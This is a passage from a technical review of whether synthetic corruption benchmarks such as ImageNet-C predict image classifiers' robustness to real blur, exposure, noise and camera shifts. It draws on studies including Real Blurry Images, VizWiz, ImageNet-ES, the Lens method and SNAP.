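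$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy on the new set that an ordinarily trained classifier with ImageNet accuracy $x$ usually reaches. A value of 0 means that the classifier does as well as its clean accuracy predicts.

AugMix augments training pictures with random combinations of simple operations, such as shifting a picture or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment distorts each training picture by passing it through an image-enlargement or compression network whose internal values have been randomly altered. Using both raised ResNet-50's average accuracy under synthetic corruptions from 41.6% to 58.3%. But its effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, rose only from −0.8 to −0.1 points.

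Taori and colleagues then correlated effective robustness to synthetic corruptions with effective robustness on each natural test, leaving out the ordinarily trained models.

| Natural test | Correlation with the average of all corruptions | Correlation with defocus blur |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied poses and settings) | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong) | 0.02 | −0.05 |
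| Frames from ImageNet videos | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Frames from YouTube videos | 0.50 | 0.56 |

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (Taori et al., 2020) concluded that robustness to synthetic corruptions predicts robustness to natural changes weakly at best, and that training on larger and more varied datasets was the main thing that helped with natural changes.

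This is good evidence that a high ImageNet-C score doesn't make a classifier reliable in general. It is much weaker evidence about whether synthetic corruptions match real ones, because nobody chose the photographs in these tests for being blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. A network could handle real blur well and still score no higher on a set with hardly any blurred photographs. The video frames are the most likely exception, since video often has motion blur and strong compression, and they also gave the highest correlations. But Taori and colleagues didn't sort the frames by quality, and they found that networks trained on blurred pictures had no significant effective robustness on the new datasets.

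The choice of measure also makes a large difference. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) compared 21 models by their loss of accuracy, without subtracting what clean accuracy predicts. By this measure, robustness to ImageNet-C and robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.25 in the other study. The two studies used different models, so the measure may not explain the whole gap.

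Laugros and colleagues also found that the choice of corruptions matters. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, within which training on one corruption tends to help with the others. Benchmarks with three corruptions from each category had an average correlation of 0.75 with five natural tests, compared with 0.70 for ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C's correlation with one of those tests, a set of hand-drawn sketches, was 0.64. Blur and noise algorithms don't produce anything like a sketch, so a correlation of this size evidently doesn't require the two kinds of image to look alike.

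### Real Blurry Images

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, replied to an early version of Taori and colleagues' paper. Their reply included ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet's categories, on which AugMix and their own DeepAugment clearly helped. It also included Real Blurry Images, the part relevant to photographic degradation. They searched Flickr for the names of ImageNet categories together with the word "blurry", and kept 1,000 photographs from 100 categories.

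The table gives percentage error rates for a ResNet-50 with various changes to its training or design, and for the larger ResNet-152. The simulated blur column shows the average error across ImageNet-C's four blur corruptions.

| Network | Clean ImageNet | Simulated blur | Real Blurry Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| with pretraining on 10 times as much data | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
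| with self-attention (links between distant parts of a picture) | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 |
| with adversarial training (on pictures altered to fool it) | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |
| with speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| with style transfer (pictures repainted in artistic styles) | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 |
| with AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| with DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| with both AugMix and DeepAugment | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
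| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

(For ResNet-152, the four separate blur figures in the paper average 72, not 58. They match AlexNet-relative scores from another of its tables, so they are probably a copying error.)

Every change that lowered the error on simulated blur also lowered it on real blur, and adversarial training raised both. Across the ten networks, the two errors have a rank correlation of 0.94. Clean error has a rank correlation of only 0.47 with error on the real photographs, so here simulated blur predicted performance better than clean accuracy did. The clearest example is the combination of AugMix and DeepAugment, which made the network slightly worse on clean pictures but cut its error on real blur by 7 points, a gain that general accuracy can't explain.

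The simulation exaggerated how much augmentation helps, though. Compared with the plain ResNet-50, the combined augmentations reduced error by 20 points on simulated blur and 7 on real blur, while ResNet-152 reduced it by 7 and 4.4. The augmentations' lead over ResNet-152 was therefore 13 points on simulated blur but only 2.6 on real blur. Someone choosing between a larger network and more augmentation would rank them correctly using ImageNet-C but overestimate the difference.

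Real Blurry Images is also small, with 1,000 photographs, so each error rate has a 95% margin of about 3 points either way. The 7-point gain is well outside that margin, but the gains of about 2 points from speckle noise, style transfer and self-attention could be chance. The set has no sharp versions of the same photographs, so odd subjects and compositions may contribute as much as blur to the 58.7% error. The search also relied on the word "blurry" appearing with a photograph, which favours pictures whose owners noticed the blur, and perhaps intended it, over slightly soft ones that nobody remarks on.

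Within these limits, the experiment supports training transfer for blur. It also gives some support for rank agreement, although nine of the ten networks are versions of ResNet-50. It doesn't test resemblance, because nobody compared the simulated blur directly with real blur. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded more broadly that ImageNet-C is a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness, but the experiment covers only blur, one of the benchmark's four groups of corruptions.

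### An older street camera

The same paper includes a test of a change in camera, using StreetView StoreFronts, a dataset of shop fronts cropped from Google StreetView pictures and sorted into 20 types of business. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on pictures from a newer camera system and tested them on about 10,000 pictures from that system and a similar number from an older one, keeping the year and region the same.

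| Training | Error, new camera (%) | Error, old camera (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27.2 | 28.6 |
| with speckle noise | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| with style transfer | 29.9 | 31.3 |
| with DeepAugment | 30.5 | 31.2 |
| with AugMix | 26.6 | 28.0 |

The older camera raised the error by only 0.7 to 1.4 points. Two test sets of this size can differ by about 1.2 points by chance, so the test was too mild to tell the methods apart. AugMix had the lowest error on both cameras, but its error rose by 1.4 points, as much as the plain network's. Hendrycks and colleagues found no conspicuous and consistent sign of the camera in the pictures. In the same experiment, moving from North America to France roughly doubled every network's error.

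### Photographs taken by blind people

A much larger collection of flawed photographs comes from VizWiz, a phone app that lets blind people send a picture to remote helpers and ask what it shows. For *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) had crowdworkers check 39,181 of these photographs for six flaws: blur, too little light, too much light, poor framing, rotation and something blocking the view.

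*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) turned part of this collection into a test for ImageNet classifiers. The test, VizWiz-Classification, has 8,900 photographs showing objects from 200 ImageNet categories. Many contain several such objects, and a prediction counts as correct if it names any of them. Flaw labels exist for 7,147 of the photographs.

The table shows accuracy in percent for two of the 100 models tested. VOLO-d5 did best overall, and the ResNeXt-101 was trained on 940 million Instagram pictures. The last column shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, across all 100 models compared with photographs labelled as free of flaws.

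| Photographs | Number | VOLO-d5 | ResNeXt-101 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 3,949 | 59.7 | 54.8 | – |
| Too dark | 287 | 55.4 | 54.7 | 5.3 |
| Blurred | 2,528 | 56.9 | 50.0 | 6.0 |
| Badly framed | 3,755 | 54.7 | 48.7 | 7.5 |
| Too bright | 320 | 53.1 | 50.6 | 11.1 |
| Rotated | 1,112 | 49.6 | 41.9 | 14.6 |
| View obstructed | 169 | 40.8 | 42.6 | 17.5 |

ImageNet-C includes blur and excess brightness, but not poor framing, which is the most common flaw, or the two most harmful flaws. The crowdworkers had no separate labels for noise or compression, so the dataset they labeled can't show whether ImageNet-C's versions of those corruptions are realistic.

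The losses are also smaller than they should be because the flawed and flawless groups overlap. Each label, including the one for no flaws, requires votes from only two of five crowdworkers, so at least 1,995 photographs are in both groups.

Most of the difficulty of VizWiz-Classification is unrelated to the labelled flaws. The models scored an average of 41.9 points lower on its flawed photographs than on ImageNet, and three quarters of that drop (31.6 points) also appeared on its photographs without flaws. Blind photographers take pictures of household objects at close range and among clutter, whereas ImageNet's pictures come from the web.

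### Does ImageNet-C predict the results?

Bafghi and Gurari had ImageNet-C scores for 90 of their models, and concluded that progress on the benchmark doesn't guarantee similar progress on their photographs. For every extra 10 points on ImageNet-C, a model typically gained 5.6 points on the flawed photographs, or 4.2 for blur alone. They suspect that methods for improving robustness have become too specialised in ImageNet-C's corruptions. The smaller gains don't prove this, since scores also tend to lie closer together on a test that is hard for other reasons.

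The ranking is a fairer test, but ImageNet-C does no better on it than clean ImageNet. Across the 90 models in Bafghi and Gurari's published table, accuracy on either dataset has a correlation of about 0.89 with accuracy on the flawed photographs, so someone choosing among these models could have skipped the simulation. The correlation is also partly due to the wide range of models, whose clean accuracy runs from 32% to 85%.

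Networks of the same design with similar clean accuracy are more informative. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | VizWiz, no flaws | VizWiz, flawed | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 39.6 | 47.7 | 37.1 | 10.6 |
| with AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 10.5 |
| with DeepAugment | 76.7 | 52.9 | 46.0 | 34.9 | 11.1 |
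| with both | 75.8 | 56.7 | 44.5 | 34.1 | 10.4 |

AugMix and DeepAugment together raised the score on ImageNet-C by 17 points but didn't raise it on the flawed photographs. The score there fell by 3 points, although the plain ResNet-50's score may be unusually high. Three other versions of ResNet-50, which differ from it mainly in a built-in smoothing filter, have slightly higher ImageNet accuracy but reach only 33.4% to 35.2% on the flawed photographs. The last column of the table is less sensitive to an unusual ResNet-50 score, and it barely changes, so the augmentations didn't reduce the extra harm done by the flaws.

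The VizWiz result is hard to reconcile with Real Blurry Images, where AugMix and DeepAugment together reduced error by 7 points. Part of the explanation must be that only about half of the flawed VizWiz photographs are blurred, and learning to tolerate distortion does little to help a model recognize an object that is half out of the frame. But a gain of 7 points on the blurred half should have narrowed the difference by a point or two, even with the overlap between the groups. Bafghi and Gurari give exact scores for blurred photographs only for their five best models, so we can't tell from their tables whether AugMix and DeepAugment helped with blur in particular. The VizWiz result is closer to that of Baek and colleagues, who also found no gain from the same combination on rephotographed pictures.

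Models trained on extra data scored an average of 4.6 points higher on the flawed photographs than their ImageNet-C scores predicted, whereas models with special robustness training scored 0.2 points lower than predicted. This agrees with Taori and colleagues' findings on other natural photographs. But the scores of models with extra data still fell about as much as expected between flawless and flawed VizWiz photographs, so the extra data seems to help with unfamiliar scenes rather than with poor image quality.

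### Vision-language models and product photographs

Blind people now often use vision-language models to identify products. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four such models on 1,859 VizWiz photographs of packaged goods. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. A description counted as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety, for example "light red kidney beans", not just "beans". The researchers left out photographs in which they couldn't identify the product themselves, and checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand.

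| Flaws | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blur | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Poor framing | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and poor framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
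| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

Real blur was therefore still a serious problem for large models in 2025, at least on a task that depends on small print. Their losses were much larger than those of the ImageNet classifiers on blurred VizWiz photographs. One reason is that Garg and colleagues separated the groups more strictly, requiring at least four of five crowdworkers to agree on a flaw and removing even mildly distorted pictures from the flawless group. Another is that telling pears from peaches requires reading the label, while a classifier can recognise a tin from its outline.

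Models that did about equally well on good photographs could differ greatly on flawed ones. Llama and Molmo scored within a point of each other on photographs without flaws, but 36 points apart on rotated ones. On blurred photographs Molmo was only 2 points ahead, so the difference depended on the type of flaw.

Flaws also came in combinations, as they do when low light causes both blur and noise. Of the 592 photographs that had blur and no other flaws except poor framing or rotation, only 143 had blur alone. GPT-4.1 scored 57% on photographs with both blur and rotation, but would have scored 71% if each flaw had removed the same share of correct answers as it did alone. This result is only suggestive because the groups were small, with 75 photographs that had both flaws and 55 that had rotation alone.

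These scores are for single photographs, but users can take another if the first one fails. Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who use AI tools to describe images, and 63% said they usually needed two or three photographs to get the information they wanted. Users may therefore end up with higher accuracy than the table shows, if they can tell when an answer is wrong.

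The test included no synthetic corruptions, and its good and bad photographs showed different products. For a more direct comparison, researchers could blur the 729 good photographs with ImageNet-C's algorithms, test the same models on them, and check whether the simulated blur causes similar drops in accuracy and the same kinds of mistake as the real blur did.

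## What happens when pictures are photographed again with controlled camera settings?

Recapture provides a clean version of every damaged picture, which the VizWiz photographs lack. Researchers show a labelled picture on a screen, or print it, and photograph it again under light and camera settings they choose. The subject, composition and label stay the same, and the new damage comes from a real lens, sensor and ISP.

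Any loss of accuracy on the rephotographed pictures also includes the effect of the screen or print. In one of the two main recapture datasets, that effect may be larger than the effect of the camera settings.

### What recapture isolates

The brightness of a photograph depends on three settings. Before the tone curve, and as long as no pixel is full, it is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{ISO}\times t}{N^2},$$

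where $t$ is the time the shutter stays open and $N$ is the f-number, the focal length divided by the width of the aperture. Only $t$ and $N$ change how much light reaches the sensor. The ISO setting amplifies whatever has arrived.

Two photographs can look equally bright but differ greatly in noise. A picture taken at f/5, 1/60 of a second and ISO 250 is about as bright as one taken at f/9, 1/1,000 of a second and ISO 16,000. The second exposure collects 54 times less light, so its signal-to-noise ratio is at least seven times lower.

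Recapture mainly tests exposure and noise, because a still, flat picture in front of a fixed camera doesn't gain motion blur or a blurred background when these settings change. It provides little evidence about blur, fog or repeated compression, but it does cover underexposure, which ImageNet-C lacks.

Recapture also adds artefacts of its own:

- The displayed picture has already been through one camera, so it contains that camera's noise and clipped highlights. A street lamp in it can't be brighter than the white of the screen or paper.
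- A screen is a grid of coloured dots, and the sensor has its own grid of coloured filters. Two fine grids can interfere and produce coarse stripes, called moiré.
- A print has visible ink dots and a smaller range between black and white than most real scenes.
- The camera's auto exposure may measure the whole frame, including borders that the researchers later crop away.

### ImageNet-ES: photographs of a screen

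Baek and colleagues built ImageNet-ES, the source of the rephotographed pictures mentioned at the start, from 2,000 validation pictures in 200 ImageNet categories. They displayed each picture on a large screen in a darkened room, with two ceiling lamps on or off. Under each lighting condition, they took five shots with auto exposure and one with each combination of a fixed set of manual settings. They used 64 manual combinations for the 1,000 pictures in the validation half and 27 for the 1,000 in the test half, which gives 202,000 photographs in total.

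The test half combines three ISO values (250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter times (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second) and three f-numbers (5, 9 and 16). By the formula above, the brightest combination is about 164,000 times as bright as the darkest. Many of the photographs are therefore almost black or almost white, so an average over all 27 combinations doesn't represent the photographs people normally take.

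The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the 11 networks tested.

| Network | Original pictures | Best manual setting | Average of 27 manual settings | Auto exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 80.1 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment | 87.0 | 84.0 | 61.4 | 53.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 87.6 | 83.3 | 54.3 | 41.1 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 89.0 | 65.6 | 60.1 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 84.3 |

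With the best camera setting, all 11 networks came within about 6 percentage points of their accuracy on the originals. Displaying a picture and photographing it again therefore reduces accuracy only slightly by itself, and most of the loss at other settings must come from exposure and noise.

Oddly, eight of the 11 networks did worse with auto exposure than with the average manual setting, even though many of the manual photographs are badly exposed. Baek and colleagues' explanation is that cameras set exposure to please people, whereas networks do better with other features. A fault in the experimental setup could also explain the result. For example, if the camera metered the dark room around the screen as well as the picture, it would overexpose the picture.

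Switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy under auto exposure by only 2.4 to 4.4 points in the four networks for which Baek and colleagues report it. A dog pictured on a screen is a poor stand-in for a real dog because the screen emits light, while a real dog only reflects it. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest real objects or printed photographs as more realistic alternatives.

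### Two opposite results for the same augmentations

The 1.3-point drop after training with AugMix and DeepAugment comes from an experiment in which Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in six ways. Three used only original pictures. The other three replaced half of the originals with recaptured pictures from the validation half, leaving out any too distorted to identify.

| Augmentation | Recaptured pictures in training | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
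|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping | no | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same, plus basic colour changes | no | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| The same, plus AugMix and DeepAugment | no | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Cropping, resizing and flipping | yes | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| The same, plus basic colour changes | yes | 85.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| The same, plus AugMix and DeepAugment | yes | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

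Compared with the simplest training, the two augmentations raised accuracy by 6.4 points on ImageNet-C and left it practically unchanged on ImageNet-ES. Recaptured pictures raised it by 0.8 points on ImageNet-C and 6.2 on ImageNet-ES. Baek and colleagues conclude that recaptured pictures teach a network something that the usual augmentations do not. The three comparisons on ImageNet-C show changes of +0.8, −0.3 and +0.5 points, which are too small to support their claim that learning from recaptured pictures also helps there.

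The training and test halves share a screen, a room and a camera, so some of the 6.2-point gain may come from adapting to that setup. Similarly, networks in the ACDC tests did better in fog after training on Swiss roads in the rain.

The table of 11 networks contradicts the first finding. With manual settings, a ResNet-50 already trained with AugMix and DeepAugment scored 61.4%, 11.2 points more than the plain ResNet-50. With auto exposure, it led by 21.1 points. Its lead was larger than the gain from fine-tuning on recaptured pictures, even though it had not been trained on any.

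The most obvious difference is the amount of training. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned only on the 1,000 original pictures in the validation half. Hendrycks and colleagues, who released the augmented network, trained on the full ImageNet training set of 1,281,167 pictures together with two distorted copies of it made by DeepAugment. A network that has already learned its features may not change them much during brief fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures, so the fine-tuning result is a weak test of the augmentations as people normally use them.

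Extra training data could also explain the released network's lead. Baek and colleagues list its training data as ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million pictures, whereas the plain ResNet-50 was trained only on the usual ImageNet. If that is right, the comparison can't separate the effect of augmentation from that of the extra data.

The label is probably a mistake. In the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, training on ImageNet-21K and training with DeepAugment and AugMix are separate experiments, and no row of results combines them. A copy of their code's description on Ecosyste.ms lists the released network only as an ImageNet classifier trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Some doubt remains because the follow-up *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) repeats the label and credits the weights to the earlier AugMix paper.

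If the network did learn from ordinary ImageNet alone, ImageNet-ES is evidence for training transfer. It also gives some support for rank agreement. ResNet-152 and the augmented ResNet-50 have nearly the same accuracy on the original images, but the augmented network leads by 7 points on photographs taken with manual settings. It also does better on ImageNet-C, with a mean corruption error of 53.6%, compared with 69.3% for ResNet-152 and 76.7% for the plain ResNet-50. Three related networks can't establish a general pattern. The same augmentations brought no gain on VizWiz, which is compatible with the ImageNet-ES result if they help with damaged pixels but not with badly framed or rotated objects.

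### Printed pictures and the Lens method

The follow-up, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, replaced the screen with prints. Baek and colleagues printed the 1,000 test pictures on paper-like A4 PVC sheets and fixed each one to a board 28 cm from the camera. They photographed each print under six combinations of lamp strength and direction, using the same 27 manual settings and five auto exposures each time, which makes 192,000 photographs. They left out complete darkness because an unlit print comes out black.

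When the camera photographed prints instead of a screen, average accuracy across 12 network versions fell from 65.6% to 21.4% with manual settings and from 59.8% to 34.2% with auto exposure. Prints only reflect light, so short exposures that suit a bright screen leave them very dark.

The paper's main proposal is a way to choose camera settings for a network instead of a person. The method, called Lens, photographs the scene with several settings and runs the network on every photograph. It keeps the one with the most confident prediction:

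$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\,\max_c\,P(c\mid x_p).$$

Here $x_p$ is the photograph taken with setting $p$, and $P(c\mid x_p)$ is the probability the network assigns to category $c$ for that photograph. The method requires no labels or further training.

Lens raised average accuracy to 85.6% on ImageNet-ES and 59.8% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse, about 26 points more than auto exposure both times. Taking all 27 photographs of a scene requires 2.41 seconds, but using only the 18 fastest settings takes 0.16 seconds. With those 18 settings, EfficientNet-B0, a small network, lost no accuracy on the screen pictures (78.6% against 77.8%) but fell from 39.6% to 31.4% on the prints, which often need a long exposure.

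If these results hold generally, better camera settings can prevent much of the loss from real degradations, and training networks to tolerate bad pictures is less urgent. Baek and colleagues argue similarly, noting that a small network with Lens beats a network 50 times its size with auto exposure.

### A challenge from four new setups

In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) reported that Lens's advantage disappears when someone else prints and photographs the pictures. They randomly chose 20 of the 1,000 source pictures and recaptured them in four ways, using a Sony camera, five light levels and the same 27 manual settings.

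The four setups differ in print size and lens zoom. At 600 dots per inch, a picture 500 pixels wide prints 2.1 cm wide if each pixel becomes one dot. Yuan and colleagues printed the pictures at that size for two setups and 13 cm wide for the other two. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of 12 network versions on each setup and on the released photographs of the same 20 pictures.

| Setup | Typical width after cropping (pixels) | Auto exposure | Lens | Best single manual setting | Average manual setting |
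|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small print | 310 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 31.2 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 840 | 60.9 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 37.4 |
| Large print | 1,920 | 86.3 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 56.4 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 5,190 | 87.6 | 87.0 | 87.3 | 58.9 |
| Released ImageNet-ES-Diverse | 280 | 28.4 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 19.8 |

Print size alone changed accuracy under auto exposure by 27 to 32 points. In all four new setups, auto exposure did about as well as the best single manual setting and slightly better than Lens. It was far behind only in the released photographs.

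With only twenty pictures, each one is worth 5 percentage points, however many networks and lights the average includes. These pictures are also harder than most, since Lens scores 49.0% on their released versions and 59.8% on the full dataset. The deficits of 0.6 to 1.6 points in the new setups could easily be chance. But Lens led by 21 points on the released photographs of the same pictures, so an unlucky choice of pictures doesn't explain why the lead vanished.

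Yuan and colleagues also photographed four scale models (a dog, two cars and a frog) under three lights. Auto exposure scored 62.5% and Lens 51.4%. The test covered only 12 combinations of object and light, so it adds little beyond showing that Lens has no large advantage there either.

### Why the released prints are so difficult

Baek and colleagues also appear to have printed the pictures very small, judging by the released crops. Most sources are 500 pixels wide and appear about 280 pixels wide in the crops, while the one 2,304-pixel-wide source in the sample appears 1,370 pixels wide. Sources with more pixels were evidently printed larger. Unless someone shrank the files afterwards, a typical picture covered only about 0.2% of the camera's frame.

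Yuan and colleagues offer four explanations for the poor results with auto exposure: the quality of the prints and of the recapture, the area in which the camera measured light, the lamps, and differences between the cameras. They did not test these separately. The explanation based on the measured area seems plausible because many of the released auto-exposure photos are dark. A camera that measures light from a mostly white page will reduce the exposure, which makes a small picture in the middle too dark.

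However, the first new setup also used a tiny picture on a white page and a camera that measured light across the frame, and its auto exposure came within 1.3 points of the best manual setting. So the white page can't be the whole explanation, unless the Canon and the Sony expose such a page very differently. The released photographs also look blurrier than the new ones, which exposure alone wouldn't cause.

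Print size also affects which network comes out ahead. These are the scores of three ResNets with auto exposure:

| Setup | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small print | 20.0 | 33.7 | 64.3 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 30.0 | 49.0 | 61.0 |
| Large print | 70.0 | 86.3 | 71.0 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 71.3 | 84.7 | 71.7 |

The augmented network leads by a wide margin on small prints, as expected from ImageNet-C, but on large prints the augmentations barely help and the bigger network wins. Averaged over the 27 manual settings, the augmented network still beats ResNet-152 in every setup, but by 15 to 18 points on small prints and only 1 to 2 on large ones. AugMix and DeepAugment seem to help mainly when a picture has lost its fine detail. A ranking from recaptured pictures therefore depends on how much detail the printing destroyed, which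 is unrelated to the camera settings under study.

Yuan and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with a screen, so their results don't directly refute those of ImageNet-ES. The ImageNet-ES results for manual settings are fairly trustworthy, since the best settings nearly restored the original accuracy. Its auto exposure scores are less trustworthy. They come from the same laboratory and camera model as the prints, but for most networks they fall below the average score for manual settings, which didn't happen with the prints. I expect a different arrangement would change these scores considerably and shrink the augmented network's 21-point lead under auto exposure.

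Both groups also report an "oracle" that uses the correct label to pick the best setting for each picture. Yuan and colleagues take its high scores as a sign that better exposure control could still bring large gains. But the oracle counts a picture as correct if the network labels any one of its photographs correctly, so lucky guesses raise the score. On ImageNet-ES it averaged 95.4%, more than the 90.7% that the networks reached on the undamaged originals. For the scale models it had 288 settings to choose from and scored 97.9%. A real controller can't use the correct label to select lucky guesses, so the achievable gains must be smaller than the oracle's.

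### SNAP: real objects instead of pictures

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, photographed real objects instead of screens or prints. They arranged two to five objects of one kind, such as cups, ties or keyboards, on a table, and made 10 scenes for each of 10 categories. They photographed every scene with a Canon camera on a tripod at 1,000 lux, about the light of an overcast day, and at 10 lux, roughly twilight. A computer stepped through the shutter times, ISO values and f-numbers, with each step doubling or halving the brightness. They discarded photographs that were more than 95% pure black or pure white, which left 37,558.

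These photographs have real depth, reflections and shadows, and no earlier camera has processed them. But they have no motion blur because nothing moves, and no colour casts because Kotseruba and Tsotsos set the white balance by hand. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also acknowledge that using a single camera is a limitation. Phones would be more relevant but are harder to control.

#### Camera settings in training data

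Before taking any photographs, Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined the camera records of 13 image collections for training and testing vision models. The collections list about 1.3 billion pictures, of which 980 million were still available. Only 44.7 million, or 3.3% of the total, had a recorded shutter time, ISO value and f-number. For ImageNet, the share was 3.8%.

Within that fraction, photographers used some form of automatic exposure for 72% of the pictures and manual exposure for 26%. The settings cluster around ISO 100 to 400 and shutter times of 1/30 to 1/125 of a second, which indicates well-lit rooms and daylight. Two of the three ISO values in ImageNet-ES's test half, 2,000 and 16,000, are far above that range.

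The audit partly shows how often each strength of degradation occurs. It suggests that heavy noise is rare in the photographs that networks learn from, so ImageNet-C exaggerates its importance by weighting all five severity levels equally. But few pictures have these records, and websites such as Flickr keep them more often than others do. The records also describe photographs that people chose to publish, which are probably better than the ones an app or a robot has to classify.

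#### Accuracy at different exposures

To compare settings, Kotseruba and Tsotsos used the exposure value

$$\mathrm{EV}=\log_2\frac{N^2}{t}-\log_2\frac{\text{ISO}}{100},$$

a logarithmic version of the brightness formula turned upside down. They then counted in stops from the camera's automatic choice. One stop up doubles the brightness, and one stop down halves it.

All 23 classifiers did best within two stops of the automatic exposure. In that range, eight of the top 10 matched or exceeded their ImageNet accuracy. Auto exposure therefore worked well for classifiers when the camera photographed real objects on a table, which further suggests that the setup caused its failure in the two recapture datasets.

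Accuracy fell on both sides of that range, and classifiers did worse on underexposed pictures than on overexposed ones. ImageNet-C's brightness corruption covers only overexposure, so it leaves out the exposure error that harms classifiers more. The 16 object detectors, by contrast, did worse on overexposed pictures.

Large networks trained on a lot of data performed best. A ConvNeXt model trained on two billion captioned pictures stayed above 70% accuracy on photographs five stops too dark, which look almost black, and eight stops too bright, which look almost white. The only augmentations used in its training were random cropping and erasing. This agrees with the VizWiz results, where extra data helped more than robustness training, although here the networks trained on more data were also larger.

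Some errors were unrelated to exposure. Most networks trained on ImageNet failed to recognise current phones, because ImageNet's pictures of phones mostly date from before 2009 and show keypads and folding cases. Averages over all 10 categories therefore understate how well these networks handle the exposures.

#### Different answers to nearly identical pictures

SNAP contains many photographs of the same scene at the same brightness, taken with different combinations of camera settings. People can barely tell them apart, but networks often label some correctly and others wrongly.

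To measure this inconsistency, Kotseruba and Tsotsos divided the standard deviation of the scores in each group of such photographs by the mean score, and counted the group as inconsistent if the result exceeded 1. Even the five best classifiers were inconsistent on nearly 10% of the groups, and some others on more than 20%. Classifiers were also inconsistent on well-exposed pictures.

The measure is stricter than it sounds. Suppose a correct label scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the network gets a share $p$ of a group right. The ratio is then

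$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

which exceeds 1 only if $p$ is below one half. A network that recognises the cups in 60% of the photographs and misses them in the rest counts as consistent. The true rate of changing answers must be higher than the published one.

The photographs in a group are similarly bright but differ in noise and focus. An exposure at ISO 6,400 collects 1/64 as much light as an equally bright one at ISO 100, so its signal-to-noise ratio is at most one-eighth as high. Less of the table is in focus at f/5.6 than at f/22. Noise and slight defocus may therefore cause many of the changed answers, and the measure doesn't distinguish these changes from arbitrary ones.

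Researchers could also use the same groups to test simulated noise directly. They could add noise to the ISO 100 photograph, using either ImageNet-C's formula or a calibrated sensor model, and check which version causes the same mistakes as the real photograph at ISO 6,400.

#### Comparison with people

Kotseruba and Tsotsos also asked 13 vision-language models and 43 people to name and count the objects. Each person saw 200 photographs on a calibrated monitor in a dark room. Each one appeared for 0.2 seconds, followed by a blank pattern that limited further processing by the brain.

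Across all exposures, people answered 66% of the questions correctly, and the best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, answered 77% correctly. On well-exposed pictures, people answered 89% correctly, and the three best models answered 77% to 80% correctly. People did no better than guessing on photographs more than three stops too dark, which looked black on the monitor, but they did better than nearly all the models on overexposed photographs.

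The models do better than people on dark pictures partly because they receive the exact pixel values and can use differences of one or two levels out of 255, while a person has to see those differences on a screen within a fifth of a second. All 13 models are small, open ones from 2024 or earlier, so the gap between models and people on well-exposed pictures is probably out of date. Most of that gap came from counting. Four of the models already beat the people's best score of 98.3% when the task was to pick the right category from a list.
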